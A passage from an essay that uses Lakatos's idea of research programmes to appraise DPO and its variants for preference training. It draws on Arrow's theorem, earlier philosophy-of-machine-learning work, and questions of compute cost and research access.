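PPO beats DPO on two of the three criteria, DPO beats best-of-n on two, and best-of-n beats PPO on two, so counting criteria produces a cycle with no winner. The criteria correspond to voters in an election, and in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general way of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, engineers who call a design the best overall face the same difficulty, and later versions of the theorem cover some cases in which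 the criteria are measured numerically.

A developer can judge whether DPO was an improvement by deciding which criterion matters most, as laboratories routinely do. But two laboratories with different priorities can then reach different answers without either having the facts wrong. Someone who calls DPO "just engineering" therefore still has to say what they are measuring.

### Two precedents in machine learning

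In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues use Lakatos's framework to appraise the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. The core they describe is that brain computation is best understood by modeling it with these networks, which is close to a recommendation about tools. This weakens the claim that Lakatos's terms suit only programmes built around laws of nature.

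Doerig and colleagues judge the programme highly progressive, and their best evidence is a set of predictions. Researchers used networks to design images that made neurons in living brains fire more strongly than any natural image had. Another group derived a simple map of object types from a network trained to recognize objects. The map matched the responses of cells in a part of the macaque brain where nobody had found a clear pattern. These are novel facts by almost any standard. Some of the other evidence is weaker, because Doerig and colleagues also count revising a model to fit brain data better as progress. They also work in the field they are appraising.

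The precedent also partly supports the skeptic. Doerig and colleagues say that their field tests hypotheses about mechanisms and has different goals from engineering. They warn against taking whichever network scores best on engineering benchmarks and comparing it with the brain without a clear hypothesis. By that standard, work that explains why DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests would qualify for a Lakatosian appraisal, but a paper that offers only a new loss and a table of scores would not.

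Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, take a position between the two sides. They study "model-types", such as neural networks or decision trees, and find that commitment to one works much like a research programme, guiding which problems researchers choose and which solutions they consider. When a neural network fails, its supporters adjust the settings or blame a shortage of data or computing power, as Newtonians blamed an unseen planet. But they add that a model-type is not made of hypotheses the way a research programme is, and they leave open how useful the old terms are.

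DPO is much smaller than a model-type, yet people treat it in some of the same ways. Its users choose problems that suit a fixed set of comparisons, look for solutions among similar losses, and attribute disappointing results to the settings. This is the behavior Lakatos described, but Dotan and Milli doubt that there is a theory underneath it.

Dotan and Milli also argue that a commitment to a model-type changes what counts as a fair test. Neural networks won four computer vision competitions in 2011 and 2012 with little effect on the field, then transformed it by winning the ImageNet contest. They think ImageNet's size was an important reason. Its 2010 edition had about 1.5 million images, compared with fewer than 20,000 in its main predecessor, and neural networks do best with large amounts of data and computing power. Their success on ImageNet encouraged researchers to judge all methods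 under those conditions.

Comparisons of DPO and PPO raise the same issue. If DPO needs a quarter of the compute, a fair test with equal compute would let DPO users try four settings for every one that PPO users try. A test with unlimited tuning for both would favor PPO, which is harder to set up. Dotan and Milli point out that measuring progress by accuracy alone, regardless of the computation required, is a value judgment. The skeptic who says that compute is irrelevant to progress has made that judgment without defending it.

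### Did DPO let more people run experiments?

Lower cost might also matter because it affects who can afford to take part. Dotan and Milli argue that the need for expensive chips concentrates power in large companies and rich countries. They quote Emma Strubell and colleagues, who warned in 2019 that researchers with good ideas but little computing power would have to work on other problems. A cheaper method could reverse some of this.

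New tools, as well as new theories, have changed sciences. Nightingale's examples are radio astronomy, which began with the radio telescope, and oceanography, which military sonar transformed. Solid-state physics took shape after engineers had built the transistor, and grew because industry kept producing effects that needed explaining. Dellsén, in *Understanding Scientific Progress*, defines progress in terms of access, as making results public so that anyone can understand a subject better. A cheap training method meets that definition only indirectly, through the results people publish using it.

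DPO plausibly widened access in this way, but none of the studies discussed above measured it. Li, working alone, tested DPO and many variants, which would have been harder with a reward model and reinforcement learning in every run. However, Li's main models were small, and any method is practical on small models. Spangher and colleagues did thousands of runs on a model of similar size, some with reinforcement learning.

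Comparing the methods carefully can also take as much compute as they save. The experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues would occupy 64 chips for about ten days, which is more compute than many university groups have.

Open model weights and public preference datasets spread at about the same time as DPO, so it would be hard to tell which of them caused a rise in small-scale research after 2023. A better test would take groups with similar access to models and data and compare their preference-training experiments before and after DPO appeared. Even when cheaper training lets small groups train their own models, they may still rely on a large company for the labels, because popular DPO recipes used GPT-4 to judge the comparisons.

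### What survives if the skeptic is right?

Most of what researchers have learned about DPO would still hold if Lakatos's terms did not apply to training methods. The table shows what would happen to several claims in that case.

| Claim | Status if the skeptic is right |
|---|---|
| DPO needs no separate reward model and no fresh samples during training | Unaffected |
| DPO trains models as good as PPO's | Still testable, with mixed results |
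| Training on very similar pairs can make preferred answers less likely | Unaffected, as a finding about neural networks |
| No variant reliably beats well-tuned DPO | Unaffected, as a result on particular tests |
| Some variants repair faults that earlier losses created | Still a fair complaint about wasted effort |
| Overoptimization in DPO counts as a success for the earlier RLHF work | Matters only for the history |
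| The variants are a degenerating series | Fails, except as a loose comparison |

The claims that fail are about a whole series of methods and who deserves credit for the series. Carnap's case is an exception because Lakatos objected there to people working on problems of their own making, which engineers can do as easily as philosophers.

The skeptic has the stronger case about individual losses and about cost. A new loss that trains the same model for less money is a useful tool, but calling it progressive in Lakatos's sense would misuse the word. The objection is much weaker against work that explains how models learn from comparisons. Gao and colleagues, Razin and colleagues, and Geng and colleagues all made general claims that further training runs could have contradicted. Such claims can form a series, and we can ask whether the later ones predict more than the earlier ones. To answer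 the objection for DPO variants as well, their developers would have to use the idea behind a loss to predict what it will do to a model that nobody has trained yet, and publish the prediction before running the experiment.
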